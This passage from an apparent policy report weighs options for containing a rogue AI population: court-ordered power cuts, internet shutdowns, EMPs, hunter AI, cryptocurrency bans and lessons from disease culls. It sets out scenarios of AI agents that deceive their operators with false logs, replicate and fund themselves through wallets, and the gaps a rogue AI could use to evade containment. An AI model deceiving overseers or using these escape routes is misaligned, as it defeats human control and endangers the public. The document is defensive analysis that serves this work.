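| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
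| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies, internet exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection spoils the attempt, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

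Anthropic took the third step in June and OpenAI took it in July, and neither needed to go further. Colgan and colleagues consider what happens when a developer can't or won't act. They deliberately describe something smaller than a civilisational emergency, since officials might ignore legal obstacles in an emergency of that scale.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a commercial model and adapts them for cyber operations. It runs the agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer can't switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's copy. The agent has created so many credentials in the firm's name that nobody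 has a full list, and it gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

Several safeguards fail together in this story, which would be unlikely if the failures were independent. Four safeguards that each had a one-in-five chance of failing would then all fail only once in 625 cases. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI could cause the failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. If a single deception with a one-in-five chance of success disabled all four safeguards, the chance of them all failing would be one in five.

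Officials would then have to find the computers. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the huge facilities used for training. Uncertainty about the location also multiplies the collateral cost. Suppose a colocation building has 200 tenants, each of which would lose $50,000 a day without power. Cutting off only the tenant running the rogue AI would cost $50,000 a day, while cutting off the whole building would cost $10 million. If investigators could only narrow the search to 20 such buildings and shut them all down, the cost would be $200 million a day, even though 19 of the buildings were not involved.

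Even if a utility cut power to the right data centre, the machines might keep running. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and switched to backup power. If the data centre shared its power line with other customers, cutting the line could black them out while the AI kept running on diesel generators. The operator is much better placed than the utility to shut down the AI, because it can also stop the generators and may be able to switch off one tenant's equipment without affecting the others.

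If the operator refuses to shut a system down, the realistic option is to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They also accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if the agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In Air and colleagues' experiments, a model needed 30 to 60 minutes to replicate, so a court would have to act very quickly.

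### Shutting down the internet

If copies of a rogue AI were spreading across the world, a government might try to cut the connections between them. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways to do this in a catastrophe.

One way to shut down the internet uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest "Tier 1" networks withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of the companies that run these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

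Another method is to attack the domain name system. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, which browsers' lookups ultimately depend on. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical option. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. But an AI that had stored the numerical addresses of other copies of itself could still contact them after ordinary users had lost the web.

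Finally, governments could disconnect the cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. However, satellites and private connections would remain, and Vermeer considers it impossible to complete a physical shutdown quickly enough to be useful.

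All three methods would at best contain the AI. Copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, and defenders would still have to organise their removal from each machine without the internet. The strongest argument for a shutdown is therefore that it gives defenders more time, provided that they could still search for copies while it lasted.

Vermeer expects massive economic harm but does not estimate it in dollars. National internet shutdowns, which governments usually order during protests, elections or exams, give some idea of the scale. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost at least $90 million in lost telecoms and internet revenue. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, added up the costs of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries for the Brookings Institution.

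West's method, which later online calculators such as NetBlocks' Cost of Shutdown Tool built on, is roughly

cost = daily GDP × digital share of the economy × days

Multiplying daily GDP by the digital economy's share of it gives a quick estimate for any country with basic statistics, but the result depends heavily on that share. American output is about $84 billion a day. If the digital economy accounts for 10% of it, a national shutdown costs $8.4 billion a day. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), written for Facebook, estimated the loss in highly connected countries at 1.9% of daily GDP, which would be $1.6 billion. These daily figures differ by a factor of about five, and the total would also depend on how long the shutdown lasted.

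The formula can overstate the cost of a short shutdown if people postpone their purchases, and understate the cost of a long one, since a business that can survive two days offline may not survive two months. It leaves out people who die because they could not call an ambulance. It also counts no lost output outside the digital sector, even though a farmer may need a phone to sell vegetables.

Looking at actual losses does not fully solve the problem, because governments often shut down the internet during crises, which also cause losses. Kashmir's chamber of commerce estimated that businesses there lost about $2.4 billion in the four months after August 2019. India had cut off communications, imposed curfews and sent in troops, so the losses can't be attributed to the internet shutdown alone. The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator is meant to separate such effects statistically, using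 data on past shutdowns and protests. That is a better approach, though it still relies on shutdowns being comparable.

Governments that shut down the internet often leave some connections open for banks, hospitals and their own offices, as Iran did in 2019 when it kept much of its domestic network running. In a shutdown against rogue AI, copies of the AI could use those connections too. Officials would have to choose between exemptions that let the AI communicate and a complete shutdown, which would probably cost more per day than the published estimates suggest.

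### Electromagnetic pulses and hunter AI

Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents, considers two stranger options. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulses would induce high voltages in wires and could destroy electronics.

At its peak, such a pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and many electronic devices have some protection against voltage surges. Each explosion produces strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

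The pulse would probably damage public infrastructure more than the AI. Large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be better shielded than most buildings, while long power lines pick up more of the pulse. People could lose electricity, water and telephones while the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable and that cutting the target's power would be better if defenders know what it is.

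Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control only with extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it at all, and recommends investing in resilience against the second kind. An electromagnetic attack could make control impossible to regain by destroying the equipment that people would need to fight back.

The other option is to use AI against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete rogue copies. Defenders could give a hunter whole data centres, whereas rogue copies might have to rely on whatever processing power they could find on hacked machines. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly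 speculative.

Vermin and hunters would both have to break into innocent people's computers. Vermin would slow those computers down on purpose, and a hunter might delete a legitimate model that it mistook for a rogue one. A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed the patch that would keep Blaster out. Its search for new machines generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks at the US Navy and Air Canada.

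Welchia's author gave the worm an expiry date, and it removed itself from computers after the start of 2004. Vermeer would ideally include a similar kill switch in digital vermin but warns that the rogue AI could discover it and use it against the vermin. A hunter AI poses a harder problem, because the restrictions that keep it under human control may also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. If defenders removed those restrictions and then lost control of the hunter, they would face a second rogue population, one with its own data centres.

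## Banning cryptocurrency or blocking its networks

A rogue population that loses one set of computers can rent more if it has money. Permissionless payment systems such as Bitcoin are an obvious way to hold that money. To use Bitcoin, a person or program generates a secret number called a private key. Whoever has the key can spend any coins sent to the address derived from it. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, a public record of every payment, so no bank can freeze the balance.

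A government that wanted to cut off this money could act against the exchanges and banks that swap coins for ordinary currency, the miners or validators who add payments to the blockchain, the software people use, or the internet traffic that carries the payments.

### Why a rogue AI might want a wallet

Identity checks are a real obstacle for an AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which models could start cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but fell short of full replication, partly because they struggled to verify an identity. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no such check, so Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, treat it as a necessary part of any AI agent that supports itself. Such an agent has to break even:

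E[*R*] ≥ *C*

where E[*R*] is the revenue it expects over some period and *C* is what it spends on computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its copies must also start up faster than defenders take them down. An agent that meets only the first condition can have a full wallet and still stop when somebody switches off its server.

An AI agent may not need to earn much to pay for its own server. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, within the $24 to $48 a day that a server for one of the smaller self-replicating models would cost. But the money came through a publishing platform, which can ask its authors to identify themselves.

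Some agents already hold their own money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that agents on a system called Spore.fun have wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents, some of which have died out. Such agents can run on sealed hardware, so even the person who launched them can't extract the keys. People set up Spore.fun on purpose, but Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports a case that nobody intended, in which an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Mining on ordinary graphics processors pays very little, but it needs no customers, and an agent copy running on a hacked machine doesn't pay for the electricity.

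### Exchanges and banks

Governments can most easily restrict cryptocurrency at the point where it is converted into ordinary money, because exchanges need bank accounts and banks need licences. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency, although owning it stayed legal. Zebpay, one of the country's largest exchanges, closed its Indian trading business that September. Other platforms switched to person-to-person trading. The buyer pays the seller directly from an ordinary bank account, so the bank sees only a transfer between two people, and the platform holds the coins until the seller confirms payment.

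India's Supreme Court struck down the central bank's order in March 2020 as disproportionate. The court accepted that the bank could act before any harm occurred, but found that it had not shown that dealing with exchanges had damaged any institution it regulated. The bank had also not properly considered narrower measures, even though its order had crippled a lawful business. A government that closed exchanges because of a suspected rogue AI population could fail the same test if the population had not yet done any visible damage.

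Nigeria's central bank went further in February 2021 and told banks to find and close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrency. Trading moved to person-to-person platforms and private chat groups. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Nigerians received $2.4 billion in May 2021, up from $684 million the previous December. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled over those months, so part of the increase reflects the higher price. Still, the ban clearly didn't stop the trade. Chainalysis put the total at about $57 billion for the year to June 2023, when the ban was still in force. The central bank eased the ban in December 2023 and let banks serve licensed cryptocurrency companies.

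Person-to-person trading requires users to trust strangers, and a seller who unknowingly accepts stolen money may have their bank account frozen. Nigerians had lawful reasons to avoid the banks. In October 2020, organisers of protests against police brutality turned to Bitcoin donations after losing access to their bank accounts.

A rogue copy might not need an exchange. Qu and colleagues list companies that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and a growing number of cloud services accept it too. But those companies have to pay their staff and electricity bills in ordinary money. If they could no longer convert their coins, they would probably stop accepting cryptocurrency, so a bank ban could harm a rogue population through its suppliers even if the copies never used a bank.

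Freezing stablecoins would be more precise than banning cryptocurrency or blocking its networks. Stablecoins are tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens at any single address, which would cut off an identified rogue wallet without affecting other users. A copy of the AI could avoid this risk by holding Bitcoin, but the value of its savings would then rise and fall with Bitcoin's price.

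### Miners and validators

Bitcoin miners collect payments into blocks and compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block to the blockchain. In May 2021 China, which then had nearly half of the world's mining power, began closing its Bitcoin mines. In September its central bank and nine other agencies declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

After China banned Bitcoin mining, its measured share of mining fell to zero but soon rose again. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) found a sudden rise in covert mining, and *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reported a 21% share for December 2021. Some miners probably never left but went uncounted, because the Cambridge figures rely on internet addresses to locate mining, and miners can disguise them.

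By the end of October 2025 China was back in third place with 14% of the world's mining power, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The miners were using cheap electricity and spare capacity from a boom in data centres. The data firm CryptoQuant, quoted by LexisNexis (2025), put the share at 15–20%. The world's total mining power had grown roughly sixfold since the ban, so China's 14% probably represented more computation than its near-half share in early 2021. But newer machines use much less electricity per calculation, so China's miners may have used less electricity than they did then.

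The ban forced miners to sell their machines, ship them abroad (many went to Kazakhstan) or hide, but it barely affected people who wanted to send a payment. The world's mining power fell by about half, and blocks slowed for a few weeks until Bitcoin's software automatically made mining easier. The software adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. If 90% of miners stopped at once, blocks would take about 100 minutes instead of ten, and the first adjustment would come only after about 20 weeks. Payments would be slow and expensive in the meantime but would not stop.

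Governments could instead order miners to keep working and leave out certain payments. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, validators do the job of miners. They put up money as a deposit and take turns proposing blocks. If a share *s* of miners or validators refuses to include a payment and a block normally takes time *b*, the average wait is

wait = *b* / (1 − *s*)

| Share that refuses the payment | Average wait on Bitcoin | Average wait on Ethereum |
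|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 17 hours | 20 minutes |

A copy that pays its rent once a week could tolerate any of these delays. To stop a payment completely, a majority would also have to reject other miners' blocks that contained it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) concludes that a government can't halt transactions unless it controls most of the network, which is hard. This may be easier than it sounds, because most miners work through pools that share the rewards, and in 2025 two pools, Foundry and AntPool, together often found about half of Bitcoin's blocks. But miners can switch pools within minutes.

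### Tornado Cash

The best-measured attempt to ban cryptocurrency software began on 8 August 2022, when the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where coins came from, and it runs as a set of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits. Later, they prove they know a secret created for the deposit and withdraw the same amount to a new address, without revealing which deposit was theirs. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the right one.

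The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer Tornado Cash. The mixer also had lawful users, some of whom sued. The appeal court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes a man who used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers, and another who turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to money laundering, so a ban on all mixing would have affected about three dollars of other money for every dollar of known laundering. People who had never used Tornado Cash could also get into legal trouble, because anyone can send coins through it to somebody else's address without asking.

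Use of the mixer fell sharply, though studies disagree about how much. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from about 1,184 to 307, and that deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reported that daily deposits fell by about 83% in the first weeks. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that use fell by more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains.

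The last figure probably compares the sanctions period with an unusually busy one. Cristodaro and colleagues say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but their table counts only about 202,000 deposits between the launch and June 2025, which is about a year's worth at that rate. A fall of roughly three quarters is therefore the safer long-run estimate.

The studies also disagree about whether money returned to the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that after a rush of withdrawals, the total in every Ethereum pool except the largest rose above its level before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a continuing decline, in which the pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. However, deposits minus withdrawals in their table come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, compared with the 200,000 or more they report before the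 sanctions. That looks more like a partial recovery than a continuing decline.

The sanctions worked mainly by frightening people and companies around the software. The mixer's websites went offline, popular wallets disabled access to it, and exchanges blocked coins that had passed through it, but its contracts kept running. Ethermine, then a large mining pool, stopped processing the mixer's transactions, but enough others continued. Two validators that together handled about 40% of blocks kept accepting blocks that included the transactions, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). Those blocks paid 15–23% less in fees, so the validators weren't accepting them for money. From August 2023, nearly all the blocks with these transactions that the two validators accepted came from a single company, which suggests that a government with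 authority over a few firms could have done much more to stop the transactions.

Determined users found ways around the restrictions. They could still reach the contracts by typing commands, and a new address costs nothing. Only 75 of the 487 addresses that deposited after the sanctions began had deposited before. An AI agent would find typing commands easier than most people do, so the sanctions would probably have deterred many lawful users before they hindered a rogue copy.

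In November 2024 the appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The law allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and the court held that property has to be something a person can own. In 2020 more than 1,100 volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over the pools. After that, nobody could change or delete the code or stop anyone from using it, so nobody owned it. The court noted that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. It called the Treasury's concerns legitimate but left it to Congress to update the 1977 law.

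The ruling is narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning may not protect services that somebody still controls. Sanctions law might also be a poor fit for rogue AI, because an AI that holds its own keys is neither a foreign country nor a foreign person.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). It kept one developer, Roman Semenov, on the list (OFAC, 2025). Another, Roman Storm, was convicted in New York that August of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in use by June 2025. A ban can therefore have a lasting effect on lawful users even if a court overturns it.

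### Network traffic

Bitcoin's traffic was once easy to recognise because its computers usually connected to one another on port 8333 and sent messages unencrypted. *Hijacking Bitcoin* (2016) calculated that a single network operator, Hurricane Electric, could intercept more than 30% of all Bitcoin connections. An attacker who intercepted half of one computer's connections could keep it unaware of the newest blocks about 60% of the time.

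Developers have since closed some of these gaps. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) notes that version 23.0 of Bitcoin's main software addressed the reliance on one port. Since April 2024, the software has also encrypted connections by default when both sides support it, which makes the data look random. More than half of the Bitcoin computers that accept connections use Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses.

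A censor could block all traffic that looks random. China's national firewall began doing something similar in November 2021 to stop tools for evading censorship. Researchers who worked out its rules estimated in 2023 that applying them to all traffic would block about 0.6% of ordinary connections. The firewall limited the damage by checking only about a quarter of connections, and only those to certain foreign data centres. If a country with a billion connections an hour applied the rules in full, it would wrongly block about six million of them, many from businesses and people using VPNs.

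Even blocking cryptocurrency networks might not stop a payment. A Bitcoin transaction takes only a few hundred bytes, and a copy of a rogue AI can create one offline and send it through any website, chat service or satellite link that reaches someone outside the blocked area. A government can block exchanges' websites to stop people from trading, but a program that already has a wallet doesn't need those sites.

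*Tithonus* (2018), a design for smuggling news past censors inside Bitcoin transactions, assumed that states would be unwilling to block or seriously hinder cryptocurrency. In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining and trading, which showed that at least one large state would accept the consequences. But China has not tried to stop every Bitcoin message from crossing its borders, so the assumption may still hold for network traffic.

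### Who would pay for a blanket ban

The largest group is people who own cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large cryptocurrency holdings, estimated in 2025 that about 716 million people owned some but only 40 to 70 million used it in a given month. All cryptocurrencies together were worth more than $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025 and less than $3 trillion by February 2026. If a worldwide ban halved a market worth $2.5 trillion, holders would lose $1.25 trillion on paper. The market lost about as much in those four months without any ban. But owners who accepted the risk of a falling price didn't necessarily accept that a government might make their coins unusable.

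People who send money home would lose less in total, but the loss might hurt them more. McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that stablecoins carried about $390 billion of real payments in 2025, a small fraction of the trillions that moved on blockchains. Roughly $90 billion of those payments were wages and remittances. If the people making them had to switch to services that charged three percentage points more, they would pay an extra $2.7 billion a year. The three-point gap is an assumption. The World Bank put the average cost of sending $200 abroad at about 6.5% in early 2025, while the cost of using stablecoins depends mostly on what recipients pay to turn them into cash.

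In countries with high inflation, people also use stablecoins to save in dollars. Turkish prices rose by about 31% in 2025, so someone who kept the equivalent of $500 in lira notes all year lost nearly $120 of purchasing power. An interest-paying bank account or, if available, dollar notes would have reduced the loss. Chainalysis estimated that Turkey received almost $200 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2025 and Nigeria $92 billion. Much of this was speculation, especially in Turkey, so the totals greatly overstate how much people depend on cryptocurrency to protect savings.

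Stablecoin companies would lose their whole business. More than $300 billion of stablecoins were in circulation by late 2025, and Tether alone reported a profit of over $10 billion for the year. Its customers would all want their money back at once, and Tether would have to sell more than $100 billion of US government debt to pay them. A fast ban could disrupt markets used by people who have never owned cryptocurrency. An orderly ban would give issuers months to wind down, but rogue copies could use that time to spend or convert their money.

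### Displacement, higher costs and starving a rogue population

Critics argue that bans only move activity elsewhere. Liu Honglin, a Chinese lawyer quoted by LexisNexis, said of mining that "you simply cannot stop such activities completely". The behavior of Chinese miners and of Nigerian and Indian traders supports this view. After India imposed heavy taxes on cryptocurrency in 2022, Indians moved more than $3.8 billion of trading to foreign exchanges in under nine months, according to an estimate by the Esya Centre, a think tank in Delhi.

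The main evidence that restrictions can reduce use comes from Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. A mixer's users depend on one another for anonymity, whereas a miner needs only electricity and a buyer. When cautious users leave a mixer, those who stay become easier to trace, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Cristodaro and colleagues caution that they couldn't see how much mixing moved to other services, so the fall in Tornado Cash's use doesn't prove that laundering declined.

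Shrinking the cryptocurrency market would not by itself stop a rogue AI population from paying its expenses, because they would be a tiny share of the market. If 10,000 copies each spent $30 a day, they would need about $110 million a year. Chainalysis estimated that criminals and sanctioned groups received at least $154 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than 1,000 times what the copies would need. A market 90% smaller could still handle their payments.

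Higher costs matter much more. Suppose each copy earns $40 a day and spends $30, and starting a new copy costs $60. The $10 daily surplus pays for a new copy every six days. If a ban forces copies to give up 10% of their income to middlemen, the surplus falls to $6 and a new copy takes ten days. At 25% there is no surplus, and the population stops growing. A ban that left plenty of trade going at a worse price would have failed by the usual standards, but it could still slow the growth of a population that barely broke even.

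A ban would do much less to a population of AI copies that earned well. A copy with an income of $200 a day could lose 80% of it and still have $10 left after expenses. Copies on hacked machines pay no rent, so losing income would hardly stop them from running. If a ban left other copies unable to afford rent, it might encourage them to steal computing power too. The ban would work best against copies on rented servers, and defenders can also approach the owners of those servers directly.

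A successful ban might also deprive investigators of evidence. Every Bitcoin payment stays on a public record, and copies of a rogue AI that shared a wallet or repeatedly paid the same hosting company would leave a trail connecting them. If a ban drove the copies to use stolen bank cards and gift cards instead, investigators would have to piece together the same trail from the private records of many companies in many countries.

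## Destroying healthy animals, trees and machines to stop a spread

Cutting off a rogue population's money or network access leaves its copies on the machines they have already reached. To remove them, defenders would have to wipe or disconnect those machines, including some not known to be infected. Animal and plant health authorities have long had the same problem with hidden infections, and they often destroy healthy hosts, meaning animals or plants that are not known to be infected but live close to infected ones.

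### How a ring cull works

An infected host can often spread a disease before anyone can detect the infection, so destroying only the hosts with symptoms leaves hidden cases that keep spreading it. In a ring cull, officials destroy every host within a fixed distance of each detected case, assuming that most of the hidden cases are nearby.

Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015), in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, simulated ring culls against citrus canker, a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and makes it drop early. Their simulation began with 2,000 trees, two of them infected, scattered over a square two kilometres wide, about the density of backyard citrus in urban Florida. On average, an infected tree began to spread the disease after ten days but showed symptoms only after 110. Inspectors came every 90 days and noticed 80% of the trees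 with symptoms. Sixty days later, crews felled those trees and all others within a set radius of them.

The number of trees in a ring of radius *L* is

trees = *D* × π × *L*²

where *D* is the number of trees per unit of area. The model assumes that the chance of infection falls exponentially with distance. If the trees are evenly spread, the share of a tree's direct infections that land outside the ring is

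share missed = (1 + *L*/*α*) × *e*<sup>−*L*/*α*</sup>

where *α* sets how far the disease travels. In the model *α* is 20 metres, which makes the average distance 40 metres.

| Radius | Trees in the ring | Direct infections outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 38 m | about 2 | 43% |
| 75 m | about 9 | 11% |
| 159 m | about 40 | 0.3% |
| 579 m | about 530 | almost none |

Cunniffe and colleagues found that a radius of 159 metres gave the lowest median loss, 132 of 2,000 trees, counting both diseased trees and healthy ones that the crews felled. Without a ring, the median loss was 1,980. The best ring is wider than the table suggests because hidden cases have months to infect other trees, which then infect others further out. The result also depends heavily on *α*. An earlier study of real outbreaks in Miami estimated *α* at 37 metres, and at that value 7% of direct infections would fall outside a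 159-metre ring.

Culling in a ring that is slightly too small can greatly increase the number of trees lost. At 75 metres, one simulated epidemic ended after 790 days with 159 trees lost, while another with identical settings lasted 4,300 days, with 1,743 lost. Epidemics lasted longest at 63 metres, where culling slowed the disease but never caught up with it. An official worried about bad luck should therefore choose a wider ring than one who cares only about the typical result. Widening the ring to 194 metres raised the median loss from 132 trees to 149, but lowered the loss in a one-in-twenty bad case from 309 to 271.

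### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely kills adult animals, but it spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries that have it lose export markets. Britain's 2001 epidemic lasted seven months. Officials slaughtered the animals on 2,026 infected farms and pre-emptively on another 8,570, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). More than six million animals died. About 2.3 million of them were killed on welfare grounds, many because movement restrictions stopped farmers from taking them to food or shelter.

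Modellers advising the government in March 2001 predicted that the epidemic would keep growing unless officials culled faster and more widely. From 22 March, officials culled sheep within three kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. On 27 March they introduced the most disputed measure, the contiguous cull, which covered farms bordering an infected one. They aimed to kill the animals on infected farms within 24 hours of a report and those on neighbouring farms within 48, but rarely managed it.

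The veterinary scientist Paul Kitching and two colleagues later attacked the models as untested and based on poor data. They argued that new infections had peaked before the contiguous cull could have had much effect, and that it would have been enough to use the older methods of stopping the movement of animals and culling those on infected farms and on farms with a known link to them.

Tildesley and colleagues then simulated the epidemic again, with records of which farms officials had actually culled:

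| Neighbouring farms culled | Farms that lost animals (95% range) | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Part, lowest-risk farms first | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Part, highest-risk farms first | 9,287 (7,965–10,743) | 191 |
| All | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| The real epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |

On these figures the contiguous cull saved farms overall, even though officials concentrated on small sheep farms when cattle farms were at greater risk. The simulations suggest that this choice led to the loss of another 1,000 to 2,000 farms. As few as several per cent of the farms culled pre-emptively may have been infected. If the share was 3%, about 8,300 of the 8,570 farms were uninfected. Culling them could still slow the disease, because a virus spreads less easily when there are fewer animals left to catch it.

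The simulations don't settle the argument, however. The real total of 10,598 farms is well within the range for an epidemic with no contiguous cull, so the outcome alone can't show that the cull was needed. The new model was also adapted from one from 2001, so it kept many of the assumptions that the critics rejected. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* notes that the original model reproduced the regional pattern well but correctly identified only about 12% of the farms that reported the disease. It could help a minister decide whether Cumbria needed a wider cull, but it couldn't reliably predict which herds would be infected.

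A single national rule also suited some places much better than others. In simulated outbreaks that began in Cumbria, culling neighbouring farms reduced the average loss from 9,207 farms to 6,018. In Surrey, where livestock farms are sparse, it raised the average loss from 30 to 32. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is far more dangerous than culling too much. But they measured only the number of farms lost, so a healthy herd that officials killed against its owner's wishes counted the same as an infected one.

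Some farmers barricaded their gates or went to court. In late April the press found a white calf, soon named Phoenix, that had survived for days among the carcasses after a cull in Devon. The government spared the calf and, from 26 April, exempted some cattle and rare breeds on farms next to infected ones from the cull. Cases were already falling, which made it easier to relax the policy. Britain recorded its last case on 30 September and eradicated the disease.

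### Citrus canker in Florida

A ten-year campaign to eradicate citrus canker from Florida cost the US government more than $1 billion and failed. Inspectors found the disease on backyard trees near Miami's airport in 1995. Crews began by targeting citrus trees within 125 feet (38 metres) of an infected one, a distance that had seemed to work against an outbreak in the 1980s. According to the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010), they first cut these exposed trees back to bare wood, then from late 1996 removed them completely. Homeowners objected that nobody had shown that their healthy trees could spread the disease, and sued. In early 1998, a judge stopped the felling and the state suspended the removal of exposed trees.

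The 1,900-foot rule came from research in Miami. For *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002), Gottwald, Sun and colleagues surveyed 18,769 trees in five areas, estimated when each diseased tree had caught canker, and measured its distance from the nearest tree that was already infected. The longest distances in a 30-day period ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres, depending on the area and the month. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 3* (2004), a group of scientists, regulators and growers chose 1,900 feet (579 metres) after reviewing these results, expecting it to cover most of the new infections that one outbreak would cause in 30 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a revolt against the citrus police* put the share at 95%.

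This was good evidence that 125 feet was too small, but weaker evidence for 1,900 feet in particular. Gottwald and colleagues thought their distances were probably too short, because the bacteria might have come from a tree further away than the nearest one. But people sometimes carry canker into an area on tools or clothing, and then the distance to the nearest diseased tree means little. In Cunniffe and colleagues' simulations, the best local radius varied from about 100 to 500 metres depending on the assumptions. They add that a wider ring can be justified if an escape to the rest of the state would cause very large losses. That decision depends on whose losses matter as well as on how the bacteria spread.

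The new radius was about 15 times the old one, so each ring covered about 230 times the area. In a neighbourhood like the simulated one, finding a single diseased tree would now mean destroying about 530 trees instead of two. In a commercial grove with one tree every 50 square metres, it would mean destroying about 21,000, with nearly $1.2 million in compensation at the federal rate of $55 a tree.

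Many more homeowners now had a reason to sue, and several counties and cities joined them. Between 2000 and 2004, court orders twice stopped crews from felling healthy backyard trees for about 18 months. The state won the main case on 12 February 2004, when the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the law that let officials destroy apparently healthy trees (*Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, 2004). Crews never felled homeowner John Haire's ten trees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees* reports that the trees stood inside a ring and stayed free of canker. Haire's neighbours could see these healthy trees, although ten of them prove little about a rule that everyone expected to destroy mostly healthy trees.

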